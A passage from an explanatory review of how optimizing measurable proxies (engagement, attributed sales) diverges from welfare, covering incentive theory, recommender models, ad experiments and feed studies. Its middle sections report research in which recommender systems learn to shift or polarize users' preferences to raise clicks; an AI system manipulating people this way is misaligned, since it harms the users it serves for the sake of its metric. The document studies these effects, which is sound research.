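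α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra hour on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring an hour on one task makes the other. In the denominator, which accounts for risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement and r is how strongly the worker dislikes uncertain pay. If the measurement is exact, the denominator is 1 and the best reward is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

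In this example, a teacher on a plain salary spends 20 hours a week on test material and 20 on everything else. An extra hour on test material is worth $6 to the school. If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½, each dollar of reward adds 1⅓ hours of test material and removes ⅔ of an hour of other teaching. The last three columns show the weekly gain over a plain salary, net of the cost of the extra strain on the teacher, for three possible values of an hour of other teaching.

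| Reward per hour of test material | Hours on test material | Hours on other teaching | Gain if other teaching is worth $0 an hour | Gain if worth $6 | Gain if worth $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | 24 | 18 | $18 | $6 | −$6 |
| $6 | 28 | 16 | $24 | $0 | −$24 |

A school that cares only about the tests should pay the full $6. If the other teaching is equally valuable, the best reward is $3, and paying $6 achieves no more than a salary alone would. If the other teaching is worth $12 an hour, every positive reward does harm. The school already measures the test material perfectly, so a better test of the same material would not help. But if the two tasks support each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, the school should pay more than $6.

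Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a more extreme case, in which an hour of effort costs the worker the same wherever it goes and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus at all then draws all the effort to the measured part, so a fixed wage is best. They used this case to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and anyone can record a date. A builder in a hurry may stop being careful or helpful, which the homeowner can't easily write into a contract. Commercial builders work to standards that the buyer can check, and their contracts often do include such clauses. (Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing the design.)

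Home remodelling is a relevant counterexample to the claim that developers and customers will give more general AI the same kind of objective as recommender and ad-bidding systems. The result is easy to record, but people still don't base payment on it. The theory implies that being able to measure an outcome isn't enough, and that customers must also be able to check the other things they care about, or not care about them much.

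The same reasoning can explain why a company cuts back its use of a metric it has adopted. In the table, a school that pays a $3 bonus and then learns that other teaching is worth $12 an hour should stop paying it, even though the tests are as accurate as before. Facebook's decision in 2021 to stop counting predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts fits this pattern. A feed has a limited number of places, just as a teacher has a limited number of hours, so showing more of one kind of post means showing less of another.

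The analogy fails when incentives are removed entirely. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, because most people will do some work without a bonus, but ranking software with a weight of zero on every prediction has no way to order the posts. A platform that wants weaker incentives therefore has to use something like chronological order, or add measures of what it was neglecting. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully, and platforms do something similar with their quality scores. Brown (2026) notes in *Recommended Selves* that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone, which is a reason to treat the purer models below as limiting cases.

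*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) applies the idea of neglected dimensions to a recommender. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the objective. The four amounts can't all be high at once because the sum of their squares is capped at 100. If the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, the total is 16. As the software improves the first two at the expense of the others, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. A company that checked the results when the total was 20 would correctly conclude that the objective had made things better up to that point.

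### Users with two sets of preferences

In these models, the problem comes from what the company leaves out. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) instead assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, and that it infers what they want from what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

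Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the second one's judgement counts as what the user really wants. After each item, the impulsive self is hooked with probability p and moves straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulsive self isn't hooked, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It still wants more after each item with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each of those is worth v to the user, and each item watched costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user goes on watching for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, which on average lasts another p/(1 − p) items. The expected length of a session is therefore

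T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its expected value to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if S isn't negative. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items:

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
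| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| Any higher | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can change only how moreish its content is, increasing moreishness lengthens sessions until the user suddenly quits. Sessions are therefore longest just before that point, where the user gets nothing out of the visit.

Longer sessions can also mean that users get more value. If the platform finds content that interests people for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 with p at zero, sessions grow from five items to ten and their value rises from 10 to 20. If the platform instead raises p from zero to 0.83 and keeps q at 0.8, sessions also grow to ten items, but their value falls to 5. An A/B test that counts items watched would give the same result in both cases.

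Whether engagement is a good guide to users' welfare depends on the content the platform can choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons: it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would do. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. For some content, moreishness and value rise together, and more engagement is good for users up to a point, then bad for them.

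A platform could find out which situation it is in by asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the row with p at 0.9, users wanted five items and watched 14. The platform could also ask how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction falls as sessions get very long, impulse is probably extending them. Return visits should be more informative than session length, because the reflective self chooses whether to come back. This favours the retention objectives that some companies have adopted, although in this model even a platform that counts people who quit would push users to the edge of quitting.

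The model can also help assess the break reminders that Meta has agreed to show teenagers. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value, doesn't compel anyone to keep scrolling and satisfies none of the user's appetite. With p at 0.9, the reminders shorten sessions from 14 items to about 10 and raise their value from 1 to about 5. With p at zero, they lower the value from 10 to 9.4. If people respond to reminders as the model assumes, they should help most on the feeds that people find hardest to leave.

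Kleinberg and colleagues give no data on the size of p on any real platform. Their model also leaves out habit, so yesterday's session has no effect on today's, and it assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how long the impulsive self will stay. Someone who underestimates that time would keep opening the app even when the visits leave them worse off.

### A click counts the same however much it is worth

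Engagement and welfare can diverge even when users don't act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what is best for them. On each visit, the platform offers two items, and the user picks one or leaves. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users and −1 to the rest. If p is 1%, the users who like niche items value them at 99. The platform can't identify these users until it has shown them some niche items.

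When a platform offers two popular items, users choose one on 84% of visits and otherwise leave because of random variation in mood. Replacing one of the popular items with a niche item lowers the rate to 76% for the 99% of users who don't care for niche items, and raises it to nearly 100% for the 1% who love them. Overall engagement falls, because an 8-point loss among 99% of users outweighs a gain of at most 16 points among 1%. Besbes and colleagues proved that when few enough users love niche items, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows one to anyone, however far ahead it plans.

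Their alternative policy first shows everyone one item of each kind, then goes back to two popular items for users who don't seem interested. The table compares it with the engagement-maximizing policy at different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

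The platform can thus give users 53% more value with almost no loss of engagement, without measuring value. But that figure depends on the assumption that a tiny minority value niche items about a hundred times as much as everyone values popular ones, and nearly all of the gain goes to that minority. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which tastes vary more gradually, and exploring still added a good deal of value while reducing engagement very little. Even if the 53% figure is unreliable, it still seems right that a click shows only that someone preferred an item to leaving, not how much they liked it.

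Users might try to correct a recommender by refusing to click on things they want to see less of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. As in the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose someone wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in a favourite singer. If they stay with the singer for 20 minutes on average and with calm music for 5, the software will favour the singer unless they turn the singer down more than three times in four. Each refusal reduces their enjoyment now, and the only benefit is better recommendations later.

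Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon for how far ahead users must plan. Those who plan further ahead than this can train the software to serve them, while the others end up acting in ways that serve the software's objective. The horizon can be long, partly because what the software infers from one person's behaviour depends on what other users do. Even a small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, can shorten it a lot. The model assumes that the software responds perfectly to users' strategies, which no real recommender does.

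### Russell's claim about predictable users

All these models take users' tastes as fixed. Russell claims that a system built to maximize clicks gains by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) explain in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that the danger arises when a recommender learns by reinforcement. Such a system may choose an article for its influence on the reader's later interests as well as for the immediate click.

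A recommender trained to maximize clicks can learn to change its users only if some users are worth more clicks than others, recommendations can turn the less valuable kind into the more valuable kind, and training credits later clicks to the recommendations that made them possible. Making users more predictable helps a system scored on the accuracy of its predictions, but it doesn't always produce more clicks, since a user might predictably ignore everything. Suppose a reader wants sport on half of all visits and politics on the other half. If the system can show only one article, it gets a click half the time, and it could raise that to 90% by turning the reader into someone who wants politics on nine visits in ten. If it can show two, it can offer one of each and get a click every time, so it gains nothing by changing the reader. Feeds with dozens of posts are closer to the second case,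 though a platform could still gain by making people more eager for everything it shows.

#### Selection can undo a short horizon

A myopic system gets no credit for later clicks, which seems to protect it from this problem, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this protection can be fragile. The paper calls an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learning method would learn the behaviour given enough training, and "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. In a myopic recommender, an incentive to change users may be present but not revealed.

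They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but loses a full point in the next. A program that always defects loses half a point per round, and one that always cooperates breaks even. A learner that considers only the current round should defect, and the basic version did.

Krueger and colleagues then trained many myopic learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. This is population-based training, a common way to tune machine-learning systems. Learners that cooperated scored better and were copied, and in large populations cooperation often became dominant, although each learner was still trained to maximize only its reward in the current round. Even without copying, Q-learning, another standard method, kept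 cooperating in three of five runs when set to ignore future rewards.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing an article to one type of reader made that type more interested in similar articles, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender's only goal was to predict clicks accurately. With selection among 20 learners, it became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. But the shift also happened without selection, because the researchers had built it into the environment, and at accuracies below 60% there was less of it with selection than without. They tried to fix the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in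 the game but failed on the news site.

#### Systems that look ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compares myopic and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. All the users start near 130 degrees. Users at 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so they are easier to satisfy. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy.

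Carroll and colleagues used three sets of tastes to score the items that users chose: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Scored by | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
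| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' tastes to a part of the circle where they were easy to please. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less far. A third system, which also had a long horizon but was penalized for shifting tastes, did much better on both of the other measures but got somewhat less engagement. A long horizon can therefore protect users' preferences if the objective includes them. In the model of niche content, a long horizon also reduced what a system lost by exploring, so shortening every system's horizon would have drawbacks.

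In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender chooses 30 articles in a row for one of five users, each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on others 10%. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans click on their own side's articles more often, up to 75% of the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research that found such a backlash among social media users, but simplified it heavily.

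Showing this user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If the recommender first shows n right-wing articles, and these are enough to reach the limit, it can expect 0.1n + 0.75(30 − n) clicks, which is more than 12 as long as n is 16 or less. The software learned this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics, the second quarter mainly showing articles from the other side, and the second half collecting clicks from a more partisan user. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they liked, since nothing it showed could change them. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in its training.

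A much cruder program earned about as many clicks as the learner. It picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further cause for concern, because the learner kept settling on the manipulative strategy when a nearly harmless one was available. The result also suggests that a company could forbid the manipulative strategy without losing many clicks. The comparison slightly favors the cruder program, though, since some of its random early articles would have polarized people by accident.

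### From an incentive to a deployed system

Each of these simulations builds in the effect that the system then exploits. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system could gain by changing users, a condition that is necessary for tampering but doesn't guarantee it. Russell went further in his statement to the Senate, describing preference modification as something existing systems do.

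Much of the industry's ranking software doesn't meet the conditions. YouTube's 2016 ranker and X's weighted sum are myopic, so training doesn't reward them for shaping a user's future tastes. Some systems, including Kuaishou's retention policy, count later rewards and may well have this incentive. But they would have to learn the strategy from records of what earlier systems did, among millions of items rather than three sources. Their horizons are also limited. Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 per session gives a benefit 100 sessions away a weight of only 0.6%, and someone who opens the app five times a day reaches 100 sessions in less than three weeks. Training could therefore reward a strategy that formed a habit within a week, but would barely reward one that took months to change someone's politics.

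The other route is the company's own A/B testing, which can favour a myopic ranker that happens to form habits. This testing resembles the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, but with far fewer versions and rounds. A short test can favour a version only for changes in users that happen quickly. Longer tests reveal slow damage, as Facebook's test of quality scores did, but they also give a version more time to benefit from habits it has created.

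Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of user tampering suggests a better test than watching whether users change. Under that definition, a system exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no influence on preferences. Nobody can create that condition for real users, but a company could approximate it with a model of its users. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on 7,500 simulated histories, using only what users had seen and chosen. It ranked the recommenders in the same order as the true preferences did, although it made the unpenalized long-horizon system look less harmful than it was. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real platform's records, where the true preferences aren't known and so can't be used to check it.

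Recommenders can also change what people like when doing so does not improve the outcome they are built to maximize. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which visitors to a website chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, but they differed between runs and their success had little relation to a control group's ratings of their quality. The ranking was a simple download count with no planning horizon. Removing the incentive to manipulate users would leave this kind of feedback in place. It would also not help the user in the two-selves model, whose tastes never change and who would still watch 14 items after wanting five.

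## Experiments on whether optimized advertising causes the sales it counts

Economists can use models to show that a measured outcome may differ from the one a company wants, but they have to assume by how much. Advertisers can measure the difference by withholding ads from a random group of people, counting what those people buy anyway, and comparing the result with the number of sales they had credited to the ads.

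### Credited sales and caused sales

Attribution means crediting a sale to an ad that preceded it. Under the common last-click rule, the last ad the buyer clicked gets the credit if the click came within a set period before the sale, often seven days. Looser rules also credit ads that the buyer saw but didn't click. An ad's incremental effect is the number of sales that would not have happened without it.

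Suppose a shoe company randomly divides 200,000 people into two equal groups and spends $10,000 on showing ads to one of them. The group that sees the ads makes 1,000 purchases and the other group makes 900. If the company credits the ads with every sale in the first group, it will report a cost of $10 per sale. But the ads caused only 100 sales, so each of those cost $100. A company willing to pay up to $20 per sale would think the ads were well within its limit, though they actually cost five times that limit.

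The experiment can't identify which 100 of the 1,000 purchases the ads caused, because nobody can observe how the same person would act both with and without the ads. A company can count attributed sales one by one, but it has to estimate incremental sales by comparing groups.

### eBay's search ads

eBay used to buy ads on searches for its own name, although search engines already listed its site in the free results. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, reported what happened when eBay switched these ads off. In one test it kept 99.5% of the traffic, because people who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free link instead. The ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

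It was less clear whether eBay needed ads on searches that don't mention it, such as "used guitar", because it might not appear near the top of the free results. The company stopped its Google search ads in a sample of American cities and continued them in others, then compared sales. New and infrequent customers bought more when they saw the ads. But most of the money went on ads shown to frequent customers, whose purchases the ads didn't affect, and the average return was about −63%. Estimates made without an experiment had been far higher, because people who click on search ads tend to be planning to buy already.

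The result for eBay's own name doesn't apply to every company. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), a review of the research, describes a similar test at the car-shopping site Edmunds.com, which ranks lower than eBay in free search results. Edmunds lost half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its own name. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) cites two other studies, in which paid search ads displaced free traffic equal to about 37% and 38% of the traffic they brought in. Most of that paid traffic was therefore additional, though it did not necessarily lead to additional sales.

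eBay's finding applied most directly to firms in a similar position, whose competitors didn't regularly buy ads on their names. According to the same 2019 review, only 11% of these firms stopped buying ads on their own names. Some of the others may have had good reasons to continue, such as keeping rivals out of the top slot.

### Bidding for people who would have bought anyway

eBay spent heavily on its regular customers because they often searched for things it sold. Automated bidding can direct money to such customers more systematically, since it bases each bid on the predicted probability of a sale. If the software learns from attributed sales, it estimates P(sale | ad), the probability that someone who sees the ad will buy. The advertiser needs the difference

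P(sale | ad) − P(sale | no ad).

The table shows how much this matters for two invented shoppers when the advertiser will pay $20 per sale.

| | Regular customer | New visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Bid at $20 per attributed sale | $1.02 | $0.30 |
| Bid at $20 per caused sale | $0.02 | $0.20 |

The software bids more than three times as much for the regular customer, although the ad is ten times as likely to cause a sale to the new visitor. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a program scored on how well it predicts attributed sales will learn to recognize people who are about to buy. Recent shop visits or a full shopping cart make their purchases easy to predict.

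An advertiser that suspects this may offer less per attributed sale. If 1,000 people of each type see the ad, the company records 66 sales, of which the ad caused 11, or one in six. It could therefore cut its bids to a sixth, to $0.17 for the regular customer and $0.05 for the new visitor. The average price would then be right, but the company would still bid more than eight times the right amount for the regular customer and only a quarter of it for the new visitor.

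*Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) points out that the advertiser loses nothing if likely buyers also respond most strongly to ads, because software that picks people for being likely to buy then also picks the people ads influence most. The researchers tested whether this was the case with a European online retailer and 208,538 people in a retargeting campaign, which shows ads to people who have already visited the retailer's site. The experiment randomly showed people either the retailer's ads or ads for charities. The ad platform bid for both groups aiming for purchases, so the researchers could compare people who had attracted similar bids.

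The platform bid more for people who were likely to buy. The ads raised purchases overall, but Frick and colleagues found no evidence that they worked better on these people, even though the retailer paid more to reach them. The researchers estimated that bidding this way reduced the retailer's profit and overall economic welfare. They suggested that firms estimate each person's chance of buying without ads and the effect of ads on that person, then let the platform bid only for people it would be profitable to advertise to.

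This comes close to showing directly that software maximized the number it was given to the detriment of the result its user wanted. However, the evidence comes from one retailer, and the problem should be worst in retargeting, because everyone in the campaign has already shown some interest. The ads may also have had a slightly stronger effect on likely buyers that the experiment didn't detect.

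### Can statistics replace the experiment?

Many advertisers don't run experiments, since a control group means not showing ads to some potential customers. They might hope to get the same answer by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this on 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million people. (Gordon and Zettelmeyer had made a similar comparison in 2019, with 15 experiments.)

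Facebook's testing tool randomly splits the target audience into a test group and a control group. The ad competes in auctions for both groups, but if it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. People in the control group therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign.

Gordon and colleagues first calculated the true effects from the experiments. They then tried to recover those effects using only the test groups, where about a quarter of people never saw the ad. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would convert, meaning do what the advertiser wanted. One method, matching, compared people who were about equally likely to have seen the ad. The other, double machine learning, also predicted each person's chance of converting and used both predictions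 to adjust the comparison.

The table gives the median lift. Lift is the number of conversions the ad caused, as a percentage of the conversions that the people who saw it would have made without it.

| Type of conversion | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
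| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods greatly overstated the effects. Frequent Facebook users see more ads, and they also tend to do more online. Facebook's delivery system also favours users it predicts will convert, and it updates those predictions during the campaign with data from individual auctions. Ad platforms don't store most of that data. Better targeting thus makes it harder to find a fair comparison afterwards. Gordon and colleagues thought the missing data mattered more than the choice of model, and they doubted that advertisers could do any better, since advertisers know much less about users than Facebook does.

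A lift of 5% means that out of every 105 purchases by people who saw the ad, about 100 would have happened anyway. The last-click rule leaves out most of those 100 because it ignores people who buy without clicking. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised April 2026) checked the rule against 2,226 experimental results from Meta. On average, last-click counts per dollar of spending overstated the incremental effect by a third. If people who saw an ad made 105,000 purchases, of which it caused 5,000, the rule would typically credit it with about 6,700.

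The overstatement ranged from 20% in e-commerce to 50% in retail and 100% in travel. For retail and travel advertisers, last-click counts were a less accurate measure of a campaign's effect than assuming that every campaign had the average effect. Last-click counting may also be less accurate on search engines than on Meta's apps. People open Facebook to browse, so a purchase after a click on an ad suggests that the ad made a difference, whereas someone who searches for a product may have already decided to buy it.

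### Ads that do cause sales

Most of the ads in the Facebook experiments increased conversions. *Close Enough?* covers 1,673 results, which is more than the number of experiments because many of them tracked several types of conversion. Of these results, 1,160 were positive and statistically significant, and only ten were significantly negative. If none of the ads had any effect, chance would have produced about 42 significant results in each direction. The sample covers large campaigns by advertisers that chose to run experiments, so other campaigns may do better or worse.

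Some retargeting also pays. Criteo (2018), which sells retargeting, cites a two-week experiment in which a sporting-goods retailer spent $30,500 on ads. Sales came to about $1.1 million with the ads and $1.0 million without them. The ads therefore brought in about $100,000, or $3.28 for every dollar spent, and would have paid for themselves if the retailer earned at least 31 cents on each dollar of sales before advertising costs. Crediting the ads with all the sales would have put the return at $36 per dollar, about 11 times too high.

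Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. *Incrementality Testing in Programmatic Advertising* (2021), a paper from Yahoo, reports an experiment with an insurance advertiser. Last-touch attribution, which credits only the last ad a buyer encountered, credited the company's display ads and ads designed to resemble the surrounding content with roughly 13 conversions for every 100 they caused. A likely explanation is that people saw one of these ads, thought about insurance for a while, and later arrived through a search ad, which got the credit. Bidding software trained on these records would bid too little for the earlier ads.

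The experiments show that the sales count most bidding software optimizes can overstate or understate the sales ads cause by several times, depending on who sees the ad and where. They don't support the view that online advertising is mostly waste.

### How Google came to show fewer ads

Companies that sell ads can mislead themselves too. If Google puts more ads on its search pages, revenue rises at once, and an ordinary A/B test will make the change look like a success. But the additional ads are usually less relevant than those already there. A blog post on Google's research, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), explains that people gradually look at and click on ads less, and come back less often.

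Google's engineers call this learned inattention "ads blindness". They call the opposite effect, when better ads make people more willing to look, "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) summarizes how they measured these effects. Measuring them is difficult because a group that sees more ads differs from other users in two ways at once, since its pages contain more ads and its habits may have changed. Google therefore showed one group more ads for a long period and then gave everyone the same pages. If the first group still clicks less, its members have learned to ignore ads.

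Suppose Google shows 10% more ads, and users are at first as likely as before to click on each one. Revenue from clicks rises by 10%. Over the next few months, however, users become 12% less likely to click on any given ad, and revenue settles at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original level, a loss of about 3%. A two-week test would end before most of this decline, so it would measure a gain of nearly 10%.

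Google used these measurements to predict a change's long-term effects from short tests. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), a conference paper by Google engineers, reports that studies of this type led the company to halve the number of ads on mobile searches, with large improvements in the user experience. Google's goal was still revenue rather than its users' welfare, but it counted revenue over a longer period, which on mobile phones happened to favour fewer ads.

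That depends on users spending less time on a platform when it shows too many ads, and on some platforms they hardly do. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the ads for some of them increased their time on Facebook by only 6%. A company that saw the same response would have little reason to cut its ads, however long its experiments ran. People might still learn to ignore ads, which time spent wouldn't reveal. When the extension replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones, clicks fell sharply and people used Facebook less in the long run, so targeting seems to benefit users as well as sellers.

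### Bidding for caused sales

The obvious fix for advertisers is to have the software optimize for incremental conversions. Meta announced an option to do this in late 2024 and extended it to more advertisers during 2025. The Keyword's *Meta will offer a new ad delivery model* reports that early tests produced an average of 20% more incremental conversions. Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details* explains that advertisers running campaigns to maximize website conversions can choose between "standard" and "incremental" attribution. In April 2025, Meta also began to show incremental conversions in its reports to advertisers that hadn't optimized for them, according to Swipe Insight's *Incremental Attribution feature added to Meta Ads reporting for better conversion insights* (2025).

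Since nobody can observe whether a particular sale is incremental, the software needs a model to estimate it. Gordon and colleagues (2023) describe one way to build such a model, and report that Meta independently developed a similar approach. They trained a program on past experiments, giving it each campaign's details, such as budget and targeting, and the results an advertiser would see without a control group, such as total sales and last-click counts. The program learned to predict the number of incremental conversions per dollar that each experiment had found. It could then make the same prediction for campaigns without an experiment.

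These predictions accounted for 88% of the variation between campaigns, compared with 19% for last-click counts taken at face value. Yet last-click counts were also among the model's most useful inputs. Adding them to a version that already used the campaign's settings and total conversions raised its accuracy from 46% to 85%. A biased count can be very informative when there are enough experiments to measure how its bias varies.

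The improvement is smaller for decisions, such as judging whether a campaign beat the median for its industry and type of conversion. For purchases and other final steps, the model led to a different answer from the experiment 12% of the time, compared with 19% for last-click counts.

The model also needs a steady supply of relevant experiments. Its accuracy fell to 72% for advertisers that weren't in its training data. When Gordon and colleagues trained a version on campaigns from 2019 and tested it on campaigns from early 2020, its accuracy was only 60%, against 81% for a version trained on 2020 data. A version trained without small advertisers was 30% accurate on them, against 86% for one trained with some, although the sample contained only 55 results from small advertisers. Small advertisers are the least able to run large experiments, so they have to rely on a model that may be inaccurate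 for them.

Incremental bidding therefore solves much of the problem that the retargeting experiment exposed, at least for the kinds of campaign that Meta tests often. The remaining problem is in estimating which sales the ads caused. Gordon and colleagues tested their model as a way to measure campaigns, and software that bids for high estimates may change the patterns the estimates rely on. For instance, if clicks from new customers have usually indicated sales that the ads caused, the software will target new customers who click, including some who would have bought anyway. New experiments on campaigns that use incremental bidding would reveal this, as long as someone keeps running them.

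Caused sales are also a proxy. A sale counts as incremental even if the advertiser took it from a competitor or the customer would have bought the same shoes a month later. Meta has also offered to optimize for profit and for a customer's predicted value over time, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance*. Google and Meta both responded to misleading outcome metrics by adopting ones closer to what they or their customers wanted, as the adoption claim would predict. Neither went back to selling ads as finished work for a client to approve.

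An advertiser that uses Meta's incremental setting relies on Meta's measurements, which can be wrong even if Meta is honest. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed that a bug in its testing tool had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures for about a year. A large advertiser can check independently by switching off its ads in some cities, as eBay did, and counting the sales in its own records.

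## Randomized and survey experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

Researchers can test a ranking formula by giving a random group of users a different feed. Platforms run such tests all the time but publish few of them, so academics have run their own, either with a platform's help or with browser extensions that record or rearrange what people see. Some of these studies examine what an engagement-ranked feed contains and whether its readers want it, while others test whether reading it for weeks changes people's politics or mood.

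### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the person, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Because each participant rated both timelines instead of being assigned to one feed, differences between people can't explain the results, but the design captures only immediate reactions.

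The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Hostility to the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | | −0.17 |
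| Reader's opinion of their own side afterwards | | +0.08 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average tweet in the engagement timeline was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. A difference of 0.06 corresponds to 52%, so users liked the engagement timeline very slightly more overall. They liked its political tweets less than the chronological timeline's, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking. The measured gap between what people respond to and what they say they want therefore appeared mainly in political tweets.

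Readers might misjudge an author's anger because of their own politics, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison may understate the effect of ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and so some of its influence carries over into the chronological timeline.

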